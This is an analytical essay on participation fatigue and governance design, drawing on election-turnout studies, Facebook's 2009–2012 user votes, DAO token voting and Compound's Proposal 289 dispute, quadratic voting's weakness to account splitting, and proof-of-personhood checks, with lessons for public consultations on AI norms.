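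Frequent elections also appear to reduce turnout and make parties less effective at mobilising voters, even in the most important contests. Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues (2023) found this in *Election frequency and voter turnout*, which examined elections and referendums in 22 European democracies between 1939 and 2019, along with two natural experiments and survey data.

One reason may be that people feel less obliged to vote when they have voted recently. In Kostelka's 2025 experiment, 12,221 people in five European countries read about a regular voter who missed a legislative election because he was busy at work. Some learned that he had already voted in one or three other elections that year. All participants then rated his absence from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable). The average was about 4.5 when there had been no earlier election and 4.9 when there had been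 three. People who saw voting as a duty disapproved more overall, but earlier elections softened their judgement as much as other people's.

In the calculus, each extra vote adds to the cost and can temporarily weaken *D*. The effect was only 0.4 points on an 11-point scale, however, and approving of an imaginary man's abstention is different from abstaining oneself. Kostelka suspects the real effect is larger because people excuse their own failings more readily than others'.

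Kostelka recommends holding several elections on the same day. Voters then make fewer trips to the polls but face a longer ballot, which caused the trouble in California. A developer faces the same choice between one long consultation a year and several short ones. The better option may depend on whether people find it harder to get started or to keep concentrating.

Swiss voters seem to cope with a heavier load. *Overstrained Citizens?* (Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier, 2019) used data on more than 3,500 federal and cantonal propositions. People knew most about a federal proposition when it was the only one on the ballot, and less when many cantonal propositions appeared alongside it. But the additional cantonal propositions raised turnout, perhaps because more people found something on the ballot that affected them. The researchers found no consistent sign that many votes in the previous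 year had made people less informed or less willing to take part, though they warned that even more votes could overstrain people.

Repeated surveys resemble most AI consultations more closely, but the evidence on them is thinner. The Consultation Institute's *Consultation fatigue* summarises studies of online panels, reporting that each additional request makes dropout more likely and that people who feel over-consulted put less thought into their answers. The Institute, a British body that trains people to run consultations, gives no figures. It lists the groups most likely to leave as people short of time, people with less confidence in formal processes, and communities that feel their earlier contributions made little difference.

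### Tired, or convinced that it changes nothing?

People who leave because their earlier contributions made little difference have lowered their estimate of *p*, the chance that taking part changes the result, and may not be tired. Fewer questions or a longer break might bring back tired participants, but would do little for those who think the organiser ignores their answers.

An organiser could test whether people stop because they think taking part is futile or because they are tired. If a round of input led to a change, the organiser could tell a random half of participants what had changed because of their answers, and send the other half only a thank-you note. If the first half returned more often, the belief that taking part is futile was probably keeping some people away. The organiser could also vary the length of the break before the next invitation. A higher return rate after a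 longer break would suggest tiredness, although people also forget or change their email addresses.

The Swiss results suggest that perceived influence matters. Stutzer and colleagues found that people exposed to more federal votes tended to feel more influential and more satisfied with democracy in the medium to longer term. Swiss federal votes decide whether a measure passes, so voters regularly see results. But the government has some control over when federal votes are held, so periods with many votes may have differed in other ways.

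### Facebook's user votes

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook held three votes in which users could accept or reject changes to its rules. The votes began after Facebook changed its terms of service in a way that appeared to let it keep using people's material after they closed their accounts. After protests, it restored the old terms and invited users to comment and vote on a replacement. Facebook (2009) promised that the result would be binding if more than 30 percent of active registered users voted, but excluded decisions about its products. Later changes to the rules would go to a vote only if they attracted more than 7,000 comments.

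Within weeks, five Cambridge computer scientists described the scheme as "democracy theatre". In *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*, Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009) pointed out that Facebook would write the options, define who counted as active and decide how prominently to advertise each vote. The company could therefore influence both the turnout and the number of votes required. They also warned that Facebook could keep proposing changes until users grew tired of voting and a change went through.

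| Vote | Active users | Votes cast | Turnout of active users | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | over 600,000 | 0.3% | 74% for the new rules | about 60 million |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old rules | about 270 million |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | 668,872 | under 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old rules | about 300 million |

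Facebook adopted its own proposal after each vote. In 2009, most voters also supported it. In June 2012, 297,883 people voted to keep the existing rules, according to the company statement reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. In December, 589,141 people voted against a package that included abolishing the votes themselves. Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president, announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company would adopt the package because turnout below 30 percent made the result advisory.

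The threshold made voting almost pointless for an individual, because a vote could help bind the company only if hundreds of millions of other people also took part, so *p* was effectively zero. The number of voters required grew with Facebook's membership, while the number of comments needed to trigger a vote stayed at 7,000. By December 2012, an organised group could force a vote, but a binding result required over 40,000 times as many people.

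An organised group had done so earlier that year. The June vote followed a campaign by Europe versus Facebook, a group led by the Austrian law student Max Schrems (Schaeffer 2012, *Your Voice–Your Vote?*). Its success poses a problem for Olson's argument, since thousands of people left comments despite having little to gain financially. But commenting took only a few minutes, and a handful of committed organisers did most of the work.

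After the first vote, Facebook said it would consider lowering the threshold (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*), but it was still 30 percent in 2012. Some safeguard was reasonable, because without one, fewer than one user in a thousand could have set the rules for everyone. But under Facebook's rule, anyone who didn't vote left the decision to the company, even if they didn't know a vote was taking place.

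### Did users know about the votes?

Facebook and its critics disagreed each time about whether users had been properly told of the vote. Kobie reports in *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* that the company advertised the 2009 vote across the site in several languages. But Ramasastry (2009) observed in *The Failure of Facebook's Voter Experiment* that not every user had received formal notice. Julius Harper, who had co-founded a Facebook group protesting the original change, told Ortutay that many people had not known what was going on.

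In June 2012, Schaeffer wrote that only people who followed Facebook's governance page would be notified of the vote. About 2 million users, or 0.2 percent of the total, followed it. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) quotes Schrage saying that Facebook had also used news feeds and advertisements on computers and phones, while users complained that most people had never heard of the vote. People who found the vote had to choose between two long documents without a summary of the differences. The proposed document had 37,000 characters, or roughly 6,000 words.

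Facebook made a greater effort in December, when it emailed more than a billion users, according to a spokesperson cited in Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Votes rose by about 326,000 from June. Even if the emails caused the whole increase, they produced only about one extra vote per 3,000 users emailed.

People may not see an emailed notice, however. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, analysed 5,269 comments that users posted around the final vote. Lack of notice was a prominent complaint, raised mostly after voting had closed. Some people had found the message in a spam folder or a secondary Facebook inbox. The comments cannot show how common the problem was, since people who never heard about the vote were unlikely to comment on it.

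Better notice would probably have helped, but it seems unlikely to have brought in 300 million voters. The choice was tedious to study, most people had little at stake, and the result was almost certain to be advisory.

### Can the Facebook votes show fatigue?

Turnout fell from 0.3 percent to 0.04 percent between the first two votes, but fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The votes were three years apart, and more than three-quarters of the users in June 2012 had joined after the first vote. People had a better reason to stop after the June vote, because Facebook went ahead despite 87 percent opposition. Yet the number of voters nearly doubled six months later, when the right to vote was at stake and Facebook emailed users. Some of the June voters may have given up, but it is impossible to tell from the totals how many came back.

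Written comments may have influenced the company more effectively. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012), Schrage said that Facebook had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made dozens of substantive changes in response. Schrage also attributed the final package's clarifications about sharing information with affiliated companies partly to comments and partly to discussions with regulators. Facebook alone decided which comments to accept.

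The 650,000 people who responded to the last vote had selected themselves, so they may not have represented all users. One user argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook vote results* that this was far more responses than a pollster would need to estimate the views of the whole population, but that would be true only of a random sample. If opponents of the changes were ten times as likely to vote as supporters, an 88 percent vote against would mean that only about 42 percent of all users were opposed. Facebook could easily have polled a random sample of a few thousand users, which would have been better evidence of what users wanted.

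### How dropout changes a panel

Self-selection can also develop after a balanced panel starts work, if some members leave faster than others. Suppose a developer recruits 500 people with flexible working hours and 500 who work long shifts. In each round, 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second drop out. Throughout, 40 percent of the people with flexible hours support a proposed rule, compared with 80 percent of the shift workers.

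| Rounds completed | Flexible hours | Long shifts | Shift workers' share of panel | Panel members lost in latest round | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | – | 60% |
| 1 | 450 | 350 | 44% | 20% | 58% |
| 2 | 405 | 245 | 38% | 19% | 55% |
| 3 | 365 | 172 | 32% | 18% | 53% |
| 4 | 328 | 120 | 27% | 16% | 51% |
| 5 | 295 | 84 | 22% | 15% | 49% |

After five rounds, a 60 percent majority for the rule has become a narrow majority against it, although nobody has changed their mind. The overall dropout rate has fallen from 20 to 15 percent because the people most likely to leave have already gone, so an organiser watching only that figure might wrongly conclude that the panel is stabilising.

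The organiser could correct the balance by giving each remaining shift worker more weight. To represent the original 500, each of the 84 would have to count as about six people, and each of the 295 others as about 1.7. The effective number of deciders would then be about 262, although 379 people were still taking part.

Weighting also assumes that the 84 have the same views as the 416 who left. That may be reasonable if people dropped out because their shifts changed, but much less so if they thought the developer was ignoring them, since the remaining shift workers would then be the ones most satisfied with the process. The Consultation Institute warns that repeated consultation can produce an apparent consensus because people who disagree stop responding. Sending more reminders may raise the response rate without correcting the bias, so the organiser would have to find some of the people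 who left and ask them why.

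## Who decides when votes are weighted by tokens?

In most of the large DAOs that researchers have studied, ten or fewer participants hold enough votes to decide any proposal. Wealth explains much of this, because people can buy more votes. But some of the concentration comes from rules that DAOs adopted to keep out attackers or raise turnout, and similar rules could also concentrate influence in public input on AI.

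### The life of a proposal

Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, gave its token holders control in 2020. Most major DAOs now use a system modelled on Compound's, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026). There are 10 million Compound tokens, known as COMP, and each carries one vote. The rules that Compound publishes set out five stages:

1. To make a proposal, a person needs 25,000 votes, or 0.25 percent of the total. They can use their own tokens or persuade other holders to delegate votes to them.
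2. After two days for review, the software takes a snapshot of how many votes each account has. Tokens bought after the snapshot don't count.
3. Voting lasts three days.
4. The proposal passes if it has more votes for than against and reaches a quorum of 400,000 votes in favour, or 4 percent of the total.
5. After two more days, anyone can trigger the change. Until then the proposer can cancel it, and so can anyone else if the proposer's votes have fallen below 25,000.

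A proposal contains the program code for the change, so no official has to approve or implement it. In AI consultations, the developer's staff do both.

Compound's token holders can't vote until they have delegated their tokens, even if only to themselves. ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain accounts, has the same rule, but many of its holders seem not to know it. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly 30 percent of ENS votes on an average day came from accounts with no voting power.

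*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of 48 DAOs. Half hold their votes on a blockchain, where voters usually pay a fee. The other half use Snapshot, a website where voting is free, but they rely on a trusted group to carry out the result. Uniswap, a token exchange, holds a free poll before each binding vote. More people take part in the poll, but more tokens are cast in the binding vote. In 13 of the 48 DAOs, only designated people can make proposals, so they control the agenda however widely votes are spread.

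### Turnout by holders, delegates and tokens

Turnout in a DAO can look tiny or respectable depending on whether the analyst counts accounts or votes. In July 2024, 57 accounts cast 1.32 million votes on Compound's Proposal 289, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

| Counted by | Took part | Total | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token holders | 57 | about 208,000 | 0.03% |
| Delegates | 57 | about 4,800 | 1.2% |
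| Tokens | 1.32 million | 10 million | 13% |

Those two percentages are approximate because the totals for holders and delegates are Feichtinger and colleagues' counts from January 2023. The percentages also leave out holders whose delegates voted for them, which can make a large difference. ENS, for example, required people to choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens. Many of those delegates never voted, so turnout among delegates was low, but on an average proposal about 60 percent of holders either voted or had a delegate who did.

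Even when turnout is measured in tokens, it depends on which tokens the analyst counts. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, found that fewer than 10 percent of all tokens, or up to 15 percent of those then in circulation, were used in an average vote in Compound and Uniswap. They cite a turnout of about 70 percent among shareholders of US companies.

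Accounts with more voting power vote more often, as the calculus of voting would predict. Suppose voting costs $10 in fees and time, and a good proposal would raise the value of every token by 1 percent. Someone with $500 in tokens would gain $5 if it passed, which is less than the cost of voting even if their vote is certain to decide the result. Someone with $5 million would gain $50,000, and their vote is also much more likely to change the result. Feichtinger and colleagues add that delegates who represent many people may feel some duty to vote. One exception was Uniswap's second-largest delegate, who had almost 12.8 million votes in March 2022 and had never used them.

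### How safeguards concentrated control

In 39 of the same 48 DAOs, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power, according to blockchain records from September 2025 analyzed in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026). These DAOs had the largest treasuries on Ethereum, were open to anyone who acquired tokens, and had held at least one vote in the six months before May 2024.

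One reason is that 36 of the DAOs require holders to register an account before using its tokens to vote. This helps exclude tokens that shouldn't carry votes, such as those in the DAO's own treasury or those promised to staff who haven't yet earned them. Pahari and colleagues report that on average only 21 percent of outstanding tokens, meaning those in neither category, were registered. Their table suggests that 21 percent is the share of all tokens, and that the share of outstanding tokens is nearer 28 percent.

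Only four of the 36 DAOs had more than half of their outstanding tokens registered. Two of the four register holders automatically, and a third requires an identity check before anyone can hold tokens. Goldfinch, a lending service that lets anyone hold tokens but checks the identity of voters, had less than 1 percent registered.

Many of the unregistered tokens were on exchanges or in lending services, where their owners had put them to trade or earn interest. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these exchanges and services held more tokens than were registered to vote. An exchange could register its customers' tokens, but it would then control those votes. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap in 2022, but a public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

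Fifteen of the DAOs also require *staking*, which means locking up tokens for a time in order to vote. Without it, an attacker can buy tokens, vote for a proposal that pays them from the treasury, and sell the tokens before the price falls. Pahari and colleagues found no such attack on any DAO that uses staking. But in some DAOs, holders who want the most votes and the largest share of the profits have to lock their tokens for years. Many instead use an intermediary, which locks the tokens, takes a fee, and keeps the voting rights. In return, holders get a substitute that they can sell at any time and that still pays most of the profits.

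| DAO | Longest lock | Intermediary | Intermediary's share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 4 years | Convex | 53% |
| Angle | 4 years | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Balancer | 1 year | Aura | 65% |
| Frax | 4 years | Convex | 46% |

In Curve, Angle and Balancer, one organisation has enough votes to win any majority decision alone. Token holders gave it those votes, which they cared little about, in return for income and the freedom to sell. They were not necessarily tired or badly informed.

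Most of the 48 DAOs allow delegation to raise turnout, but delegation often concentrates power further because a holder can usually choose only one delegate. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates held at least five percentage points more of the voting power than the ten largest direct voters. The gap was 19.5 points in Gitcoin, which funds public software projects. In about 40 percent of DAOs with delegation, the gap was negligible, apparently because few holders delegated. Delegation spread power more widely only in 0x, which lets holders divide their votes among several delegates.

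The evidence that these rules caused the concentration is strongest for staking, because the blockchain shows the intermediaries holding the votes. It is weaker for registration. People who never registered might not have voted anyway, and the study did not track any DAO before and after a rule change.

### How few voters it takes

Earlier studies found similar concentration. In March 2022, Fritsch and colleagues calculated that 8 delegates held a majority of the delegated votes in Compound, 11 in Uniswap and 18 in ENS. Because many delegates don't vote, even fewer could settle a typical proposal. Messias found in *Understanding Blockchain Governance* that an average of 2.84 voters cast at least half of the votes on Compound's proposals. By January 2023, fewer than ten participants held a majority in 17 of the 21 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied.

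Their figures also show that the Gini coefficient can miss differences in how concentrated voting power is. In Compound, it took 25 holders to reach a majority of the tokens but only 6 delegates to reach a majority of the delegated votes, yet the Gini coefficient was 0.996 in both cases.

Even a modest participant can decide a close vote. In April 2022, Compound's voters rejected Proposal 100, which would have replaced a rewards programme, by 499,849 votes to 492,678. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) traces the deciding vote to Blockchain at Berkeley, a student group. Any two of the eleven people with keys to the group's account could cast its votes.

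However, large delegates rarely overruled small ones. Fritsch and colleagues compared the delegates who together held 90 percent of Compound's votes with everyone else, and found that the two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 proposals. In Uniswap, they disagreed on one. Small delegates may have agreed with the large ones, but they may also have followed them, since nearly all DAOs show each vote as soon as someone casts it. The figures also leave out proposals that people never made because they expected large holders to vote them down.

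Project insiders, meaning owners, administrators and developers, can also decide votes. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) covers Snapshot votes in 872 DAOs. Insiders decided at least one proposal in 178 of the DAOs, and about 6 percent of all proposals. In a smaller set of 8,116 proposals, majority ownership of the tokens shifted shortly before 15 percent of the votes, which suggests that some people bought tokens to win.

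### Compound's Proposal 289

In 2024 a large holder known only as Humpy asked Compound's voters three times to invest treasury money in goldCOMP, a fund run by Humpy's group, the Golden Boys. The third request was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million.

| Proposal | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 247, May 2024 | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 279, mid-July 2024 | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
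| 289, late July 2024 | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

In their study of voting rules, Pahari and colleagues traced the votes for Proposal 289 to 29 accounts. In late March, these accounts held just 853 COMP and none had voted on a Compound proposal. By late July they held about 682,000 COMP, which made up almost all the votes in favour. Most of the tokens came through exchanges, but Humpy had borrowed 118,089 of them from Compound itself. In May, Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had warned about a suspicious group with 325,000 COMP, less than half the eventual total.

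The group voted late, with about 82 percent of the votes in favour arriving in the last 34 minutes. Until then, the proposal had about as much support as the one that had failed earlier in July, so its opponents had little reason to look for more votes. Voting also ran over a weekend, and Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that Lewellen thought this was deliberate.

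The proposal won by 48,555 votes, less than half a percent of all COMP. More than 35 accounts voted for it and 22 against, according to blocmates' *The A-Z of Compound Finance's Latest 'Governance Attack' Allegations* (2024). The number of accounts makes support look broader than it was, because one group supplied nearly all the votes in favour. Many of the largest holders did not vote. alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues say in *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* that these were exchanges, investment firms and other organisations that stayed out because of legal compliance, concerns about token security, or apathy.

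Protos' *Compound DAO asleep at the wheel as $25M governance 'attack' passes* suggests that the repeated proposals wore down resistance. The totals only partly support this. Votes against fell by 19 percent between the first proposal and the second, but rose by almost 10 percent from the second to the third. Still, if all 710,978 votes against the first proposal had been cast against the third, it would have failed by 28,787 votes. Humpy could not have bought more votes in response, because the snapshot had already fixed everyone's holdings. Lower turnout among opponents was therefore enough to change the result, but it isn't clear whether the missing voters were tired, away for the weekend or confident of winning.

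Humpy denied trying to steal the money. The proposal text, in Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), stated that the Golden Boys could not invest or withdraw the tokens until Compound's voters authorised it. Wintermute, a trading firm that took part in Compound's votes, objected that only the Golden Boys could carry out a withdrawal, so Compound could not recover its money without their cooperation.

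The tokens would also have raised the group's share of all COMP votes from 6 percent to 11 percent, or about 1.1 million votes, according to an estimate by alextnetto.eth and colleagues. No proposal had won a million votes in favour since December 2022, so one narrow win could have given the group lasting control, which would have been full capture.

The dispute ended in a bargain. On 29 July, Compound's head of business development, Bryan Colligan, offered to support a scheme that would pay 30 percent of Compound's current and future reserves to people who staked COMP. In exchange, Humpy had to cancel Proposal 289 that day. Otherwise, Colligan said, Compound would go ahead with a proposal to strip Humpy's group of its voting power. Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* reports that Humpy cancelled the proposal. The staking scheme still needed a vote, but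 Humpy, who held COMP, had traded a disputed win for a promise of income for COMP holders.

In August, Compound's voters voted 1,398,783 to 0 to create a guardian that could cancel proposals. That was more votes than both sides together had cast on Proposal 289. Pahari and colleagues identified seven other DAOs, including Uniswap, that were open to the same kind of attack. To guard against late surges of votes, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting, while Angle, Origin and Frax extend the voting period if a proposal reaches its quorum late.

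### DAOs that retreated from token voting

Compound kept token voting but remained dependent on a few large voters. According to a Compound proposal on Tally, a platform for DAO votes, the median margin by which Compound's votes exceeded the quorum fell from around 70 percent to 22 percent in July and August 2025, mainly because one large holder withdrew its voting power. According to another proposal on Tally, the number of voters had been falling while the number of proposals per month rose. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could a loss of interest in Compound among holders.

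Other projects have given up on their DAOs. In June 2025, Jupiter, a trading service, and Yuga Labs, a digital collectibles company, abandoned theirs, citing dysfunction and "governance theater", according to *Is There a Future for DAOs?* (2025). In 2026, Velora's DAO voted to close and hand its operations to a company, Laita Labs. One supporter welcomed the "operational simplicity", according to The Defiant's *Velora DAO Votes to Wind Down, Hand Operations to Laita Labs*. Lisk proposed closing its DAO because the company was narrowing its business to financial software.

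ENS, one of the least concentrated DAOs in the earlier studies, may also retreat from DAO governance. *ENS Proposal Signals Retreat from DAO Governance Model* (Castro, 2026) reports that a proposal published in June 2026 would move much of its treasury and daily management to a foundation with an executive director and a five-person board. In an earlier proposal to close ENS's working groups, *Replace the Working Groups with the ENS Admin Panel*, limes.eth complained that the groups drew attention to internal politics. Spreading votes more widely evidently did not make ENS easy to run.

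Tally announced in 2026 that it would close. According to The Defiant, its chief executive, Dennison Bertram, blamed weaker demand for DAO tools, which he attributed partly to regulators relaxing their approach. If he is right, some companies may have adopted token voting to reduce their legal risk rather than to let holders decide. Their departures would then be weak evidence about whether voters were tired.

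These cases don't show how common such retreats are, and ForkLog counts more than 12,000 DAOs still managing about $28 billion. The stated reasons for retreating also come largely from people who wanted the change. When a DAO votes to close, the same large holders can decide the result.

### From tokens to AI norms

The extreme inequality of DAOs should not carry over to AI consultations that give each person one vote. A survey respondent can't buy or sell votes and gets no share of the developer's profits. Token votes can also attract people who would gain from a bad decision. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes how a trader could bet on a token's price falling and then vote for something harmful. A respondent to an AI survey normally has no such incentive, although a company affected by a rule might.

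But the price of tokens also deters attackers. At July 2024 prices, the votes behind Proposal 289 were worth about $33 million, whereas creating hundreds of email accounts to comment on a model specification costs almost nothing. A free, open consultation is fairer to people with little money, but it needs another way to stop one person from posing as many.

The effects of registration are more likely to carry over because they don't depend on wealth. Each extra step before people can take part gives some of them a reason to drop out, and the DAOs with the highest registration had mostly removed the step of registering or made it unavoidable. A developer that invites a random sample of users directly will probably hear from a wider group than one that waits for people to find a feedback form.

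Late surges matter less when staff review the results before changing anything, but that review also lets a developer ignore a majority it finds inconvenient. DAO guardians have the same power. At Venus, another lending service, a guardian cancelled a proposal that had won a majority but would have handed over control of the treasury.

Staking intermediaries may also have a counterpart in paid surveys. A respondent who lets a chatbot fill in the answers still gets paid without choosing them, much as Curve's token holders kept their profits while giving Convex their votes. If many respondents used the same chatbot, its answers could dominate the results even with 1,000 participants.

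## Can a different voting rule limit the largest holders?

DAOs usually give each token one vote. Quadratic voting instead gives a holder of *w* tokens √*w* votes, so someone with 100 times as many tokens as another holder has only 10 times as many votes. For example, 100 tokens give 10 votes and 10,000 tokens give 100. This restrains large holders only if each person votes from a single account. On a public blockchain anyone can open many accounts, and a large holder who splits their tokens among them gets most of the lost votes back.

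### Why the square root?

Quadratic voting began as a way to measure how strongly people feel. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) give each voter a budget of "voice credits" to spend across many decisions. Casting *v* votes on a decision costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and three cost 9. Voters can save unspent credits for later decisions.

Suppose winning is worth *B* credits to a voter, and each extra vote has a chance *p* of changing the result, for an expected gain of *pB*. At *v* votes, buying slightly more costs 2*v* credits per vote, so the voter stops when 2*v* = *pB*, or *v* = *pB*/2. Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes.

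Suppose a proposal is worth 10 credits to each of two people but does 30 credits' worth of harm to a third. If each person has one vote, it passes two to one, although it does more harm than good. Under quadratic voting, the third person buys three times as many votes as each of the others, and the proposal fails three to two. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to people's stakes in this way. If every vote costs the same, the person with the strongest feelings buys nearly all of them. If the price rises much more steeply than a quadratic one, everyone buys about one vote, as in an ordinary election.

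The argument assumes that *p* is the same for everyone. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that this is not quite true once voters anticipate one another, but that the rule still approaches the best overall result as the electorate grows. In 2018, Lalley and Weyl advised against using the rule for high-stakes political or corporate decisions without more small trials.

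DAOs that adopt the square-root rule change the scheme in two ways. Lalley and Weyl assume that credits start out fairly divided, for instance equally, but tokens go to whoever can pay for them. Voters also use up credits when they vote, while token holders normally keep their tokens, so a strong vote on one proposal doesn't weaken their vote on the next. The DAO version reduces the effect of differences in wealth, but it no longer measures how much people care, and the proof that quadratic voting chooses well does not apply to it.

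Both versions require each person to have only one identity. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) used approximations rather than full proofs to study what would happen if a voter posed as several people. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, one voter with extreme views could do real damage by posing as one or two dozen people, if nobody expected it. If the public expected fraud, people would think a close result more likely and buy more votes, so the cheat would need hundreds of thousands of identities. Weyl thought the authorities would notice fraud on that scale, but a DAO with anonymous accounts has no such authorities.

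### How splitting defeats the rule

A holder who splits *w* tokens evenly across *n* accounts has *w*/*n* in each, and so gets *n*√(*w*/*n*) = √(*nw*) votes in total. Using four accounts doubles the holder's votes, and using a hundred multiplies them by ten.

Opening accounts costs something, so there is a limit to how far splitting pays. Suppose each account costs *c* tokens in fees and the holder leaves *x* tokens in it to vote with. Then *a* tokens pay for *a*/(*x* + *c*) accounts with √*x* votes each, which makes *a*√*x*/(*x* + *c*) votes in total. With very small balances, nearly all the money goes on fees, and with large ones the square root takes most of the votes. The total is highest at *x* = *c*, when half the tokens pay fees and the other half vote. The holder then gets

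*a*/(2√*c*) votes.

This is proportional to *a*, so the square root no longer limits large holders. If each account carries a fee of one token, someone with 10,000 tokens does best by opening 5,000 accounts that hold one token each, which gives them 5,000 votes instead of 100.

| Tokens | Votes from one account, ignoring the fee | Accounts in the best split | Votes from the best split | Gain from splitting |
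|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 5 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500 times |

The gain from cheating grows with wealth, so the rule favors large holders who cheat over those who don't. A holder of a million tokens who follows the rule loses 99.9 percent of the votes they would have had under one token, one vote, while one who cheats loses only half.

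*Concave is the New Linear* proves that no other curve solves the problem. If a rule sets votes only by the balance in an account, so that *m* tokens earn *f*(*m*) votes, a holder of *a* tokens can split them across about *a*/*m* accounts and collect about (*a*/*m*) × *f*(*m*) votes. Doubling the tokens therefore doubles the votes. Fees only raise the number of tokens each account needs. A fee that rose with every extra account a person opened could stop this, but the DAO would have to know which accounts belonged to the same person.

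Compound's Proposal 289, the disputed request for $24 million in 2024, shows that a group can win a close vote under quadratic voting by splitting its tokens among relatively few accounts. The group behind the proposal held about 682,000 tokens in 29 accounts. If it had spread them evenly across those accounts, it would have had about 4,450 votes under quadratic voting. The 22 opposing accounts held 633,636 tokens, which would have given them at most about 3,730 votes. The proposal would still have won, and by a proportionally wider margin.

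### What an attack would cost

*Concave is the New Linear* also estimates the cost of an attack, using real voting records from the ten most recent completed proposals in each of five DAOs as of April 2026. The researchers calculated how many votes all the participants together would have had under quadratic voting, and then how much an attacker would have to spend on tokens and fees to match that total.

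| DAO | Average cost, one token, one vote | Average cost, quadratic voting | Cost falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

The last column shows how much less money the attacker needs, not how many extra votes splitting brings. On Uniswap, the same $74,900 in a single account would have given the attacker about 1/259 of the votes required. The rest of the saving comes from the square root shrinking honest voters' totals. A rule that shrinks large balances even more would make the attack cheaper still. If votes grew with the fourth root of the balance, matching everyone who voted on Uniswap would cost about $1,300.

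These hypothetical attacks assume that voters carry on as before. Thousands of new accounts would probably alarm real opponents, who might turn out in greater numbers or split their own tokens. But the estimates also require the attacker to match every vote cast on either side, and a divided electorate would be easier to beat. Even if the true costs were ten times as high, an attack on any of the five would still cost less than a hundredth as much as under one token, one vote.

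### Checking that each voter is a person

Some central body has to decide who counts as a separate voter. *Identity Amortization* (2026) cites the computer scientist John Douceur's result that a system without such a body cannot in general prevent Sybil attacks, in which one participant presents many identities. An AI developer is better placed than a DAO to make this decision because it can check identities itself or hire a survey company to do so.

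Every kind of check keeps some people out and requires others to reveal something about themselves.

| Check | Who may be kept out | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document or payment card | People without papers or a bank account | Their name, which could be linked to their opinions |
| Iris or face scan | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one | Biometric data, which they can't change if it leaks |
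| Vouching by contacts | People with few contacts already in the system | A map of who knows whom |
| "Stamps" from existing online accounts | People who use few online services | Links between those accounts |
| Meeting in person at a set time | Carers, shift workers and people who can't travel | Being seen to take part |

The last four are forms of *proof of personhood*, which aims to show that each participant is a unique person without necessarily learning their name. In-person meetings, known as pseudonym parties, work because nobody can be in two places at once.

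The loss of privacy matters more for AI norms than for most DAO votes, because many of the contested questions are political or sexual. A person in a country that punishes criticism of the government might reasonably refuse to tell a foreign company both who they are and how they think a chatbot should discuss their president. If such people stay away, the check removes fake participants but makes the real ones more self-selected.

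World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the best-known biometric scheme. Its app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but users still have to visit a scanning device called an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). World had planned to resume scanning in Barcelona in February. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) records that its operator, Tools for Humanity, emailed Spain's data protection authority about the plans in January. On 13 February the authority warned that the scans could breach European data protection law. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) notes that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law, but the relaunch was postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch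 postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

Allen and colleagues note that World's co-founder Sam Altman is also chief executive of OpenAI. This would be awkward if OpenAI used World to admit people to a consultation, because a network co-founded by its own chief executive would determine who counted as a person.

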